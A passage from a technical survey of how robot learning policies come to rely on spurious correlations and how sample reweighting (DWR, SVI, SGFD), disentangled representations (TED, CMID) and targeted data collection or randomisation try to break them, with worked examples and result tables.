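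Tests become useful once the engineer assumes that force changes smoothly with weight, or when weight takes only a few values. Xu and colleagues mention that such tests are difficult and hope that reweighting can approximate what the tests are meant to find. But with continuous features, estimating the sample weights also requires assuming smoothness, because the method has to infer how common each combination of feature values is from nearby combinations.

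### Relevant features that are correlated with each other

The right torque for the robot's shoulder depends on a crate's mass and its horizontal distance. If staff keep heavy crates close to the robot, these two relevant features are correlated. Suppose the crates' colour is a spurious cue. In a weighted linear regression, the coefficient on colour, b_C, satisfies

Var_w(C)·b_C = Cov_w(C, F) − Σⱼ Cov_w(C, Sⱼ)·bⱼ,

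where F is the torque and the Sⱼ are the relevant features. If colour is independent of mass and distance taken together, every covariance on the right is zero and so is b_C. The correlation between mass and distance does not enter the argument. Removing it spends data without making colour any less influential.

Yu and colleagues designed their main simulation around this waste. Like Kuang and colleagues' simulation, it has five stable and five unstable features, and a target that depends partly on a product of three stable ones. In Yu and colleagues' version, the stable features are correlated with each other at 0.9, and the unstable ones at 0.1. All ten are initially normally distributed, so the correlations of 0.9 alone give the ideal sample weights infinite variance.

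The spurious correlation again comes from how examples are selected. Yu and colleagues kept each example with probability |r|^(−5D), where D is the distance between one unstable feature and the target's noise-free value. At r = 2.5, an example with D = 0.1 has a 63% chance of being kept, and one with D = 0.5 has a 10% chance. When r is negative, D is computed with the feature's sign reversed, which reverses the correlation. They trained linear models at r = 2.5 and tested them in environments with r between −3 and −1 or between 1 and 3. The table gives root mean squared errors, averaged over ten runs.

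| Method | Average error, 1,000 examples | Average error, 1,500 | Average error, 2,000 | Worst environment, 1,000 | Worst environment, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.435 | 0.411 | 0.428 | 0.572 | 0.554 |
| Feature selection without sample weights | 0.498 | 0.435 | 0.471 | 0.694 | 0.635 |
| DWR | 0.586 | 0.565 | 0.421 | 0.676 | 0.475 |
| SRDO | 0.601 | 0.611 | 0.433 | 0.698 | 0.499 |
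| SVI, one round | 0.374 | 0.388 | 0.380 | 0.413 | 0.445 |
| SVI | 0.356 | 0.369 | 0.357 | 0.415 | 0.380 |

With 1,000 examples, both decorrelation methods did worse than no correction, even on worst-case error. DWR's errors varied less between environments than ordinary regression's (a standard deviation of 0.043 versus 0.084), but they were uniformly high. With 2,000 examples, DWR's average error was slightly lower than ordinary regression's, and its worst-case error was clearly lower. Yu and colleagues report that DWR's effective sample size fell to as little as a tenth of the data when examples were scarce, and that DWR still left substantial coefficients on the unstable features.

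Their own method, SVI (Sparse Variable Independence), repeats three steps:

1. DWR learns sample weights.
2. A linear model learns from the weighted data. Each feature passes through a gate that can be open, closed or partly open, and a penalty on the expected number of open gates pushes the model to use few features. The setting μ of each gate serves as an estimate of the probability that its feature is stable.
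3. In the next round, DWR multiplies the covariance of features i and j by 1 − μᵢμⱼ. If both gates have a setting of 0.9, the factor is 0.19, so DWR largely ignores their correlation. If one is 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is 0.91.

At the end, SVI keeps the features whose gates are open enough and trains a new model on them, so the final model can use every example at full weight.

The sparsity penalty is there because the sample weights remain imperfect. Yu and colleagues prove that a similar penalty, the Lasso, selects exactly the stable features with a probability approaching 1 as data grow, if for every unstable feature V

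|Cov(V, S)·Cov(S)⁻¹·sign(β)| < 1,

with a fixed margin to spare. Here β contains the true coefficients of the stable features S. The unstable features may therefore stay correlated with the stable ones, within limits.

An example from Fröhlich and colleagues happens to include cases on both sides of this limit. The response is X₁ + X₂ plus noise, and three irrelevant features are correlated at 0.8 with X₁, with X₂ and with each other. The left side of the condition is 1.6/(1 + a), where a is the correlation between X₁ and X₂. This is 0.89 at a = 0.8, so the condition holds, and 1.07 at a = 0.5, so it fails. At a = 0.5, each irrelevant feature has a correlation of 0.8 with the response because it partly reflects both X₁ and X₂, which each have a correlation of only 0.75 with the response. In random forests trained on 1,000 such examples, the irrelevant features had higher importance scores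 than the relevant ones at a = 0.5, but not at a = 0.8.

The condition is not sufficient when the model is misspecified. The proof also requires the sample weights to make the unstable features uncorrelated with the part of the rule that the linear model misses. In the example of the three crates, height compensated for a curve that the policy could not express, so a penalty on the number of features would not necessarily have removed height. In the table, feature selection without sample weights did worse than ordinary regression at every sample size.

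Yu and colleagues also trained the methods on houses from one period and predicted prices in five later periods. SVI and its one-round version did better than the alternatives in four of them. But SVI can do worse than ordinary regression when features are strongly correlated within both the stable and the unstable group. In a simulation from *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* with correlations of 0.7 within each group, 1,000 examples and r = 2.5, SVI's average error was 0.706, compared with 0.602 for ordinary regression.

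An earlier remedy, from *Stable Learning via Differentiated Variable Decorrelation* (2020), sorts the features into groups and decorrelates only pairs of features from different groups. With ten features in two groups of five, that means decorrelating 25 pairs instead of 45. But as *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* points out, the method needs environment labels to form the groups, so an engineer must know which demonstrations came from which source.

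Sample weight averaging runs a method such as DWR ten times from different random starting values and averages the ten sets of sample weights. It needs neither labels nor the expert's actions. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all ten runs share, but it makes the weights more even. Suppose each set has a variance of 9 around a mean of 1, for an effective share of 10%, and any two sets are correlated at 0.5. The average of the ten sets then has a variance of 9 × (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10 = 4.95, and the effective share rises to 17%.

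The average of two valid sets of sample weights may not be valid, because it can correlate features whose weighted means differ between the sets, just as pooling two warehouses can create a correlation that neither has. The paper's proof avoids this by using the stricter version of DWR, in which all weighted means are zero. The table below shows average errors from a simulation like the one above, but with two spurious cues and training data at r = 2.1.

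| Method | 1,000 examples | 2,000 examples | 15,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.393 | 0.388 | 0.382 |
| DWR | 0.600 | 0.464 | 0.391 |
| DWR, averaged | 0.507 | 0.407 | 0.375 |
| SVI | 0.376 | 0.380 | 0.409 |
| SVI, averaged | 0.359 | 0.376 | 0.340 |

Averaging helped both methods at every sample size, but with ten features, averaged DWR still needed 15,000 examples to outperform ordinary regression on average.

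### Networks that fit every example

Even if good sample weights are found, they can have almost no effect on what a large network learns. A simple example is a model that is linear in a large number of fixed features, has more parameters than training examples, and is trained by gradient descent on squared error, starting from zero. Each step adds a linear combination of the examples' feature vectors to the parameters. Sample weights change the coefficients in that combination but not the set of parameter vectors that training can reach. If the feature vectors are linearly independent, only one parameter vector in this set fits every example exactly, and training converges to it under any positive sample weights.

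With the cross-entropy loss, used for discrete actions, the effect fades more slowly. Once an example is on the correct side with margin m, its loss is approximately e^(−m), and a sample weight w turns this into

w·e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)).

A sample weight of 5 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 5, or about 1.6. If the model can separate the classes perfectly, the margins grow without limit as training continues, and the reduction becomes a smaller share of the margin. It falls from about a third when the margin is 5 to 3% when the margin is 50.

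Experiments on deep networks are consistent with the theory. According to *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), Byrd and Lipton (2019) and Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that weighting the loss affects larger models less than smaller ones. Zhai and colleagues later extended the theoretical argument to methods that change the sample weights during training.

Wang and colleagues replied in 2021 that sample weights lose their effect because of the shape of the loss, not the size of the network. If the loss falls off with the margin m as 1/m instead of e^(−m), a sample weight of 5 gives 5/m = 1/(m/5), which acts like dividing the margin by five. This effect does not shrink as the margins grow. *Thumb on the Scale* also cites work that restores the effect of weighting by changing the loss or the margins. The paper itself analyzes a simpler remedy, retraining only the network's last layer, in the case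 where that layer has fewer parameters than there are examples. Such a model cannot fit every example, so the sample weights influence where it makes errors.

Stopping training early also preserves the influence of the sample weights. Suppose the examples' feature vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and the weights are 0.556 for common examples and 5 for rare ones, as before. By the time the error on the common examples has halved, the error on the rare ones has fallen to 0.2% of its initial value. Much later, both errors are zero. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) studies these training dynamics.

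*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small project on two-class image recognition, reports that sample weights influenced a deep network's predictions early in training. The weights also had an obvious effect when combined with a penalty on large parameters, which keeps the margins from growing, but not when combined with dropout.

How much this matters for a robot depends on how it learns. A large network that trains for a long time on a few hundred demonstrations may fit them all, in which case reweighting would do little. A reinforcement learning agent is less likely to fit all its data, because the data and its predictions of future reward keep changing.

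### Consecutive observations and a changing replay buffer

The calculations above treat examples as independent, but consecutive camera frames are nearly identical. Suppose two unrelated features each have a correlation of φ between one frame and the next, which decays geometrically over longer gaps. Their chance correlation in n consecutive frames is about as large as in

n(1 − φ²)/(1 + φ²)

independent ones. At φ = 0.99, 10,000 frames are worth about 100, so a typical chance correlation is 0.1 instead of 0.01. The formula for the effective sample size does not register this loss. If all sample weights are equal, it still returns 10,000.

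Huang and colleagues argue that features in reinforcement learning depend strongly on each other because the data is sequential, which makes reweighting harder. Neighbouring frames rarely appear in the same batch when an agent samples randomly from its replay buffer, but random sampling cannot add variety that the buffer lacks. Batches are also small. With 50 features and a batch of 256 examples, decorrelating every pair of features imposes 1,225 conditions on only 256 sample weights, so an exact solution will usually not exist.

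The data in the buffer also change as the policy changes. Suppose an engineer computes sample weights while the robot's data match the table of 100 demonstrations, where weight and height have a correlation of −0.8. Later, the robot lifts all four combinations equally often, so the unweighted correlation is zero. If the engineer keeps the old sample weights, which are 5 for heavy objects on high shelves and light ones on low shelves and 0.556 for the others, the weighted correlation is +0.8.

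Huang and colleagues recompute the sample weights for every batch, which keeps the weights up to date but exposes them to chance correlations in small samples. They therefore prioritize correlations involving features that differ between environments. They decided against SVI's sparsity constraint because, they say, it assumes that such features are only weakly correlated with the rest. In a robot task, the feature that changes may be a relevant one, such as arm length, and can be strongly correlated with other relevant features.

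## Decorrelation in reinforcement learning from images

When a robot learns from camera images, its encoder outputs unlabelled numbers rather than named features, such as weight and height, that an engineer could balance. The engineer rarely knows which numbers will matter in a new setting. Saliency-guided features decorrelation (SGFD), a method by Huang and colleagues, estimates which numbers change between training environments and reweights the training samples, mainly to reduce the correlations of those numbers.

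### How SGFD computes its sample weights

The agent trains in four environments at once, for example with four backgrounds or four torso lengths. It stores its experience in one replay buffer, with a label for the environment of each observation. Every training step then has six parts:

1. SGFD draws 128 observations from the buffer. Each consists of three consecutive frames, which the encoder compresses into 50 features.
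2. It passes every feature through five random Fourier features, so that covariances also register nonlinear dependence.
3. A small classifier predicts which environment each observation came from. It starts learning after 100,000 steps and pauses whenever its accuracy exceeds 90%.
4. SGFD computes Mᵢ, the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to feature i. It converts the gradients into pᵢ = e^(Mᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(Mⱼ) and treats pᵢ as the probability that feature i changes between environments.
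5. It adjusts the 128 sample weights in ten small steps to reduce the sum of pᵢ·pⱼ·Dᵢⱼ over all pairs of features, where Dᵢⱼ is the sum of the squared weighted covariances between the transformed features i and j.
6. The policy learns from the weighted actor loss, Σ wₜ·E[α log π(a | sₜ) − Q(sₜ, a)]. Here wₜ is the sample weight of observation sₜ, Q is the critic's prediction of future reward, and α sets how strongly the loss favours varied actions.

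An agent can also create a correlation itself. In one of the paper's examples, distracting backgrounds made a simulated walker fall more often, so falls became correlated with those backgrounds in the buffer. In a sample of 300 observations, one group of similar postures made up 50% of the observations with one background and 35.4% with another. Reweighting brought both shares to about 42%. This takes average sample weights of about 0.84 and 1.19 for that group, which are much closer to 1 than the weights of 0.556 and 5 in the earlier crate example.

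### New backgrounds and new bodies

Huang and colleagues tested SGFD in the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated jointed bodies. They used five tasks: two in which a two-legged walker walks or runs, one in which a cheetah runs, and two in which a finger turns an object. Some tests used an unseen background. Others changed the robot's parameters, such as its torso length, to values between those in training (interpolation) or beyond them (extrapolation). The table shows the sum of the average returns, or total rewards, for the five tasks. Of the five methods compared with SGFD, AMBS had the highest sum in every test. It trains an encoder to measure how similar observations are by how similar the resulting behaviour is.

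| Test | SGFD | AMBS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen background | 3,929.5 | 3,734.9 | 5% |
| New robot parameters, interpolation | 2,273.4 | 1,975.6 | 15% |
| New robot parameters, extrapolation | 2,253.1 | 1,857.6 | 21% |

SGFD and AMBS train their encoders the same way, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the sample weights. SGFD had the highest average in all 15 combinations of task and test, but many of the margins were small. SGFD scored 420.7 and AMBS 398.7 on running with the walker on an unseen background, with standard deviations of 39.2 and 32.0. Assuming five training runs per method, that difference is about one standard error. The difference is about four standard errors on turning the object with interpolated parameters, where SGFD scored 923.7 and AMBS 821.8. The paper reports five runs in its main text but ten in its appendix, so the precision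 of these comparisons is uncertain.

These returns are also indirect evidence about spurious cues, because an unseen background's unfamiliar pixels can disturb a policy even if the training backgrounds were never correlated with the right action. A test of decorrelation would keep the familiar backgrounds and change how often each one appears with each posture.

In the picking experiments, a simulated arm grasped objects using a policy that received physical quantities, including the object's mass, instead of images. Mass was the feature that varied between environments. Decorrelating all pairs of features barely reduced the correlations between mass and the other features, while SGFD clearly reduced them. The same happened in a pushing task where the object's length, width and height varied. However, these were Pearson correlations in the weighted data, which do not show whether the policy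 had stopped using mass in the wrong way.

In ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, decorrelation without random Fourier features still helped the cheetah run in the test environments, but much less than with them. Returns also fell when SGFD gave all pairs equal priority. For the running walker, Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive adjustment, which reduced the effective sample size by giving some observations such low sample weights that the agent learned less from them.

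### Which correlations does SGFD prioritise?

The stated aim is to remove correlations between changed features and all other features. Multiplying pᵢ by pⱼ serves this aim when only one feature changes. If that feature has a probability of 0.5 and the other 49 split the remaining 0.5 equally, each pair that includes it counts 49 times as much as a pair without it.

When two features have changed, the product gives the most weight to the wrong pair. Suppose arm length and background each have a probability of 0.4, and the other 48 features share the remaining 0.2. The pair of arm length and background then gets 96 times as much weight as the pair of arm length and any one unchanged feature, such as the height of the object. Using pᵢ + pⱼ instead would reduce this factor to about 2. The good result in the pushing task, where three features changed, suggests that the problem need not be severe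 with only ten features.

Greater certainty about which feature changed can also weaken the correction. If that feature's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the factor pᵢ·pⱼ for each of its pairs becomes about 25 times smaller. Because SGFD takes a fixed number of steps with a fixed learning rate, the sample weights would hardly change.

The gradients are an imperfect guide to which features change, partly because SGFD keeps their signs. If the classifier's output rises by 2 per unit of height and falls by 2 per unit of weight, the classifier relies equally on both, but height receives e⁴, or about 55, times the probability of weight. Taking absolute values would avoid this. The classifier can also learn a shortcut. If the background alone identifies the environment with more than 90% accuracy, the classifier may stop learning before it picks up the change in arm length. Huang and colleagues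 take the idea of a saliency map, another name for an importance map, from a 2020 paper by Atrey, Clary and Jensen, whose title describes such maps as "exploratory not explanatory".

SGFD also requires labelled environments that differ in the relevant features. Suppose four warehouses contain the same mix of crates and all keep the heavy ones at the bottom. Neither weight nor height helps to identify the warehouse, so SGFD does not prioritize decorrelating them, even though the robot may be setting its force by height.

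It is also unclear how much the weighted actor loss can correct. A policy flexible enough to choose the best action for each observation separately would end up the same under any positive sample weights, as would a network that fits every demonstration. The published critic loss has no sample weights. If the critic has learned to judge force by height, a larger weight on heavy crates on high shelves makes the policy follow the critic's mistake more closely. The ablations suggest that reweighting helps in practice, perhaps because the policy is not that flexible or because training ends before it fits every observation.

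More recent methods use saliency to train the encoder or the critic instead of computing sample weights. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) encourages an agent to attend to the same regions of an original image and an altered copy, and to act similarly on both. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guides the encoder towards regions relevant to how the scene will change. It also measures how well the encoder's features predict the physical state of the environment, which is more informative than a saliency map.

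### Why independent coordinates mix correlated factors

If the encoder gave each factor of the scene its own coordinate, a different background would not change the coordinates for arm length and object weight. Many methods for learning such a disentangled representation build on the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE is trained to compress an image into a few coordinates and reconstruct the image from them, and it is penalized if the coordinates depart from a simple distribution in which they are independent.

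An algorithm can't identify the factors from independence alone, even when they really are independent. Let weight W and height H be independent standard normal variables. Then (W + H)/√2 and (W − H)/√2, which each mix weight with height, are also independent standard normal variables, and no statistic of the images can tell us which pair is the original. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves more generally that, for any distribution with independent factors, infinitely many representations fit the images equally well even though each of their coordinates depends on every factor. An algorithm therefore needs labels, or built-in assumptions that happen to suit the data.

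They also trained more than 12,000 models. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They found no way to pick out well-disentangled models without labels, and no evidence that disentanglement reduces the data needed to learn a later task.

Correlated factors make the problem worse, because encouraging independence then encourages mixing them. If W and H have a correlation of −0.9, they are not independent, but W + H and W − H are, with variances of 0.2 and 3.8. After rescaling, these two mixtures match the VAE's prior exactly.

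Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that a model with independent coordinates can match the distribution of the images only if its coordinates mix the true factors, provided that those factors are dependent and some smooth, invertible function turns them into independent coordinates. A model with separate, independent coordinates for weight and shelf height would generate heavy crates on high shelves as often as on low ones, but the data contain few heavy crates on high shelves.

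An experimental study of 4,260 models introduced correlations between pairs of factors and measured how hard it was to separate the two factors in the learned coordinates. In one set of images, object size was correlated with viewing angle.

| Strength of the correlation | Entanglement of size and angle | Median for other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Weakest | 0.13 | 0.09 |
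| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The effect was smaller in two other image sets, where the scores under the strongest correlation were 0.17 against 0.13 and 0.20 against 0.16. In strongly correlated data, one coordinate often followed the line along which the two factors varied together, and another captured departures from that line, much like W − H and W + H.

A representation can mix factors without losing information. One model from the study could reconstruct large objects at angles at which it had never seen them in training. A policy could in principle recover the separate factors from such coordinates, just as subtracting W − H from W + H gives 2H. But it would have to learn to do this, and correlated data provide little training signal for it.

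Träuble and colleagues found that a small amount of supervision reduced entanglement. With 100 labelled images, the entanglement score for the strongest correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.17, though 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor often separated the factors perfectly, even though the pairs followed the same correlation. The researchers suggest that a video of a moving robot arm could supply similar pairs, because some factors stay the same from one frame to the next.

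In image classifiers, the network's design may also contribute to the mixing. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) attributes the mixing mainly to a layer that averages each feature over the whole image. Once the network is trained, the paper replaces this layer with an attention mechanism that can pick out the relevant parts of the image.

### Learning from the order of frames

The result from Locatello and colleagues does not rule out learning from sequences, in which each observation depends on the one before. In *Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2022) use the order of observations in a method called TED. While the agent learns its task, a classifier uses the encoder's output for two observations to predict whether one directly followed the other.

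The pairs that did not follow each other come from two sources. Some combine observations from different episodes, which encourages the encoder to represent whatever stays fixed within an episode, such as colours. Others combine separate moments of the same episode, which encourages it to represent what moves. The classifier gives each feature its own score and adds the scores:

y = c + Σᵢ [ |kᵢzᵢ + k′ᵢz′ᵢ + bᵢ| − (mᵢzᵢ + nᵢ)² ],

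where zᵢ and z′ᵢ are the values of feature i in the two observations and the other letters are learned constants. If the factors of the scene develop independently, the evidence that two observations are consecutive is a sum with one term per factor. The classifier can match this sum best when every feature carries one factor, so training it pushes the encoder towards separation.

To test TED, Dunion and colleagues trained agents with a narrow range of colours and then switched to unseen colours. Agents with TED recovered more quickly than agents without it. In many tasks the TED agents' returns did not fall at all, but in others they fell at first. The researchers suggest that the policy may still have given colour some weight in those tasks, since a separate coordinate for colour does not prevent the policy from using it. Adding TED to one standard algorithm also raised a disentanglement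 score (maximum 1) from 0.88 to 0.99 on cartpole, a task in which a cart swings up and balances a pole.

A higher disentanglement score does not always mean better performance. In another comparison on cartpole, CURL, which trains the encoder to recognise altered copies of the same image, scored 0.92 and an agent with TED scored 0.64, but the agent with TED recovered faster.

Dunion and colleagues acknowledge that guarantees of disentanglement usually assume independent factors, and that a learning agent's observations generally violate this assumption. *DEAR* (2024) has a similar problem. It uses a mask of the robot in each image to separate the robot's features from those of its surroundings, and assumes that the two parts of the image are conditionally independent at every time step. A robot that has learned to reach for objects puts its arm where the object is, so this assumption becomes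 less plausible as the robot improves.

### Independence among crates of the same weight

Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) argue in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* that the encoder should aim for conditional independence. Their reasoning also applies to the warehouse. Weight and height are correlated there, so a coordinate that fully captures one also contains information about the other. Forcing the two coordinates to be independent must therefore remove information about at least one of the factors, even if the encoder trains with perfect labels.

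Conditional independence allows the coordinates to be correlated to the extent that weight and height are. Among crates of the same true weight, however, the weight coordinate must not vary with the height coordinate, and among crates at the same height the reverse must hold. In symbols,

z_W ⊥ z_H | W and z_W ⊥ z_H | H.

Suppose weight and height are normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of −0.8. The camera provides noisy readings of them, w and h, each with a noise variance of 0.1. The table compares the most accurate linear estimate of weight under each of three requirements. The final columns give the share of the variation in weight that each estimate explains at different correlations.

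| Requirement | Estimate of weight | −0.8, as in training | 0 | +0.8, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.81w − 0.14h | 91.9% | 87.6% | 83.3% |
| Accuracy and independence | 1.07w + 0.46h | 69.8% | 65.0% | 60.1% |
| Accuracy and conditional independence | 0.91w | 90.9% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The figures for correlations of −0.8 and 0 match an example by Funke and colleagues with the sign of the correlation changed. (They state a noise variance of 0.01, but their results correspond to 0.1.)

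Without any requirement on the coordinates, the weight estimate uses height to compensate for noise, as the robot with the noisy scale did. Requiring the coordinates to be independent makes the reliance on height more than three times as strong and reverses its sign, because the estimate must include enough of the height reading to cancel its natural correlation with the height coordinate. Lifting a crate to a higher shelf then raises its estimated weight. Requiring conditional independence instead makes the estimate ignore height and lowers training performance by one percentage point. Reweighting with the help of a packing list had the same effect for the noisy scale.

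To apply the idea to images, Funke and colleagues give each labelled attribute its own group of coordinates. They take images that share a value of one attribute and swap the other groups of coordinates among them. A second network learns to distinguish the swapped representations from real ones, while the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. On photographs of faces in which most of the men were smiling and most of the women were not, an ordinary classifier misclassified 49% of the non-smiling men, compared with 25% for the new method. But the method needs labels with discrete values, and someone has to know which correlations the classifier should not use.

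### Using the past instead of labels

A robot rarely has labels for the true state of the scene. Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace them with the agent's own history. Their method, CMID, aims for

zᵢ(t) ⊥ zⱼ(t) | past values of zᵢ, past actions.

Given the earlier values of the weight coordinate and the earlier actions, the height coordinate should provide no further information about the weight coordinate's present value. Conditioning on past actions alone would create new dependence between features, because an action reflects several of them at once. For example, if a robot that sets its force to W − H has just applied an average force, a heavy crate must have been on a high shelf.

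The full history is too long to use in practice, so CMID conditions only on the previous time step. For each of 56 features, it finds five observations in the batch with similar previous actions and similar previous values of that feature. It then shuffles the other features among these observations. A second network learns to detect the shuffling, while the encoder learns to make it undetectable. CMID encodes each frame separately because a stack of frames would contain both position and velocity, and velocity causes changes in position.

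The main test used four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, each with two versions of the body that required different policies. In training, body A was blue in 95% of episodes and green in the rest, and body B had the reverse proportions. Colour was so an easy cue to which policy to use, although the body's shape was also visible. The table gives average returns after the researchers reversed or removed the correlation, before the agents could adapt. SVEA, the underlying algorithm, already trains on altered images to make the agent more robust.

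| Task | SVEA, reversed | SVEA with TED, reversed | SVEA with CMID, reversed | SVEA, no correlation | SVEA with CMID, no correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, swing up | 233 | 577 | 746 | 372 | 879 |
| Walker, walk | 461 | 543 | 794 | 652 | 815 |
| Finger, spin | 634 | 755 | 940 | 680 | 953 |
| Hopper, stand | 686 | 624 | 826 | 527 | 816 |

Dunion and colleagues report that CMID raised returns by 77% on average. Much of this gain comes from cartpole, and the average increase over the other three tasks is about 43%. CMID also improved returns during training in every task, so part of its advantage comes from better learning, not only from less reliance on colour. Although TED assumes independent factors, it did better than plain SVEA in three of the four reversed tests, but its results varied widely between runs.

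Further experiments on cartpole support the choice of conditional independence. A version of CMID that made the features unconditionally independent did worse both in training and after the reversal. A version that used the true state as labels also did worse in both, which the researchers attribute to classifiers for those labels being harder to train. Under stronger correlations, CMID generalised well until the probability of the usual colour reached 0.99, when its performance deteriorated but remained better than SVEA's.

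Conditioning on a single past step is a compromise. If the robot's weight readings are noisy, the previous reading does not fully determine the crate's weight, so height still helps predict the next reading. Even a correct representation, with one coordinate per factor, would then violate the condition. A longer history would average out the noise, but agents that conditioned on two or three past steps learned more slowly.

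The condition also does not rule out mixtures of features that never change within an episode. In the cartpole test, colour and pole length both stay fixed, so a coordinate that mixed them would too. Its previous value would determine its present one, so no other feature could add information about it, and the condition would hold exactly. Saliency maps of the trained encoder nevertheless show some features that respond mainly to pole length. The condition alone does not explain this, so the approximate matching of observations or the task reward may have contributed.

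CMID increased the running time by 67% on average. Dunion and colleagues tested it only on correlations with colour, and leave background videos and camera angles to future work. They note that correlations lasting over many time steps may require a longer history, and suggest combining CMID with exploration that probes the environment, so that the agent discovers sooner which features can change separately. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025) has the related goal of learning state variables that an agent can control independently of one another.

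## Breaking the correlation with new data, interventions and human guidance

An encoder can learn to separate a crate's weight from its height only if the two vary separately somewhere in its data. If the data contains no heavy crate on a high shelf, reweighting the samples can't add one. A person can set up that case in minutes, and a few such demonstrations can show whether the action depends on weight or height when thousands of ordinary ones do not.

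Take the warehouse where height mirrors weight exactly, with W = 1 and H = −1 for heavy objects and the reverse for light ones. The policy outputs aW + bH, and the expert's force varies around the right value with a standard deviation σ of 0.5. A set of 100 ordinary demonstrations determines only a − b, with a variance of σ²/100. Now the expert adds k demonstrations with heavy objects on high shelves. The policy's output there is a + b, so these determine a + b with a variance of σ²/k. The coefficient on height, b, is half of (a + b) − (a − b), and its variance is therefore

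¼(σ²/k + σ²/100).

With no unusual demonstrations (k = 0), the coefficient is undetermined. One unusual demonstration reduces its standard deviation to 0.25, five reduce it to 0.115, and 20 reduce it to 0.06. With five unusual demonstrations, adding a million ordinary ones would reduce the standard deviation only from 0.115 to 0.112.

This calculation holds for a linear policy. A large network could memorise the five crates as exceptions, although in CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels made agents miss it much less often.

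### How many combinations are enough?

Real scenes vary in many ways. Ten factors with two values each, such as a heavy or light crate, a high or low shelf, and bright or dim lighting, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. People in a user study by Dai and colleagues gave about 11 demonstrations in five minutes. At that pace, 20 demonstrations of every combination would take about 155 hours, not counting the time to rearrange the scene.

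Covering every pair of values takes far fewer set-ups. Ten factors with two values each form 45 pairs with four combinations each, and six set-ups are enough to include all 180 combinations. In the first set-up, every factor has its ordinary value, which covers the combinations where both factors are ordinary. Each factor then takes its unusual value in three of the other five set-ups, with a different three for each factor. This is possible because there are exactly ten ways to choose three from five. Any two of these choices share at least one set-up, where both factors are unusual, and each includes a set-up that the other lacks, where only one factor is unusual.

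Six set-ups still leave a correlation of +1/3 or −1/3 between any two factors, and they are too few to determine a linear policy, which has ten coefficients and a constant. Changing one factor at a time from a base set-up gives 11 set-ups, just enough to determine all 11 numbers. A design with 12 set-ups that Plackett and Burman published in 1946 removes the correlations, because all four combinations of any two factors occur equally often. Changing one factor at a time takes 5.5 times as many demonstrations to reach the same precision as this design, if the expert divides them equally among the set-ups. With 20 demonstrations per set-up, the 12 set-ups take less than two hours.

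These savings require each factor to have a separate effect, but the shoulder motor's torque depends on mass times distance. If the right action may depend on the product of any two factors, there are 45 more coefficients to estimate, and the expert needs at least 56 set-ups.

Gao and colleagues found in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (2024) that imitation policies can handle unseen combinations of factors they have seen separately, but that on a real robot this depended on also training with earlier robot datasets. A policy trained on data collected to make use of this ability succeeded in 77.5% of trials in new environments, compared with 2.5% for policies trained on data that didn't vary the factors.

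Factors also differ in how much they matter. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, from 2025, estimates how performance improves as a robot receives more data on one factor or pair of factors. Collectors can then use their remaining budget on the factors or pairs with the largest predicted gains.

### Randomisation and its blind spot

Rearranging the scene takes almost no effort in a simulator. Domain randomisation draws properties such as lighting, textures, friction and object positions at random for each training episode. This makes them independent of each other and of the task, but a person still has to list the properties to randomise.

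*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the list was incomplete. One simulated robot arm had to pick up a red cube and pass it to another arm. Six other cubes stayed in the same places throughout training, and the test removed them. The policy was an Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), which outputs a sequence of future actions at once. It succeeded in 89% of episodes with the six cubes and 23% without them. The table shows success rates without the six cubes, averaged over three training runs with 50 episodes each.

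| Training | Success without the extra cubes |
|---|---|
| ACT, six cubes in fixed places | 23% |
| ACT, six cubes with random places and colours | 34% |
| ACT, one to six cubes, 5.6 on average | 48% |
| ACT, one to six cubes, 5.2 on average | 61% |
| ACT, one to six cubes, 3.5 on average | 91% |
| Causal-ACT, six cubes in fixed places, mask chosen by search | 82% |
| Causal-ACT, the same with a random mask | 48% |
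| Causal-ACT, the same with no features masked | 2% |

Randomising places and colours helped little, because the test changed the number of cubes. Varying the number helped most when scenes with few cubes were common. Part of that gain may come from training on scenes that resemble the test.

Chen and colleagues describe ACT's failure as causal confusion, but the experiment shows sensitivity to irrelevant objects more clearly than reliance on a correlated cue. Cubes that never change cannot predict which action the expert will take next. The policy may have used them as landmarks for locating the red cube, or their absence may have disturbed its image features.

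### Searching for the relevant features

Chen and colleagues propose Causal-ACT, which does not need a list of properties. It applies the mask search of de Haan and colleagues to ACT's image features. It trains the policy with random masks, then uses reward to choose one.

The random mask alone raised success from 23% to 48%, so training with missing features, much as in OREO, accounts for about two fifths of the improvement, and the search accounts for the rest. Success fell to 2% when the policy received every feature, perhaps because random masking meant it had almost never received all of them in training.

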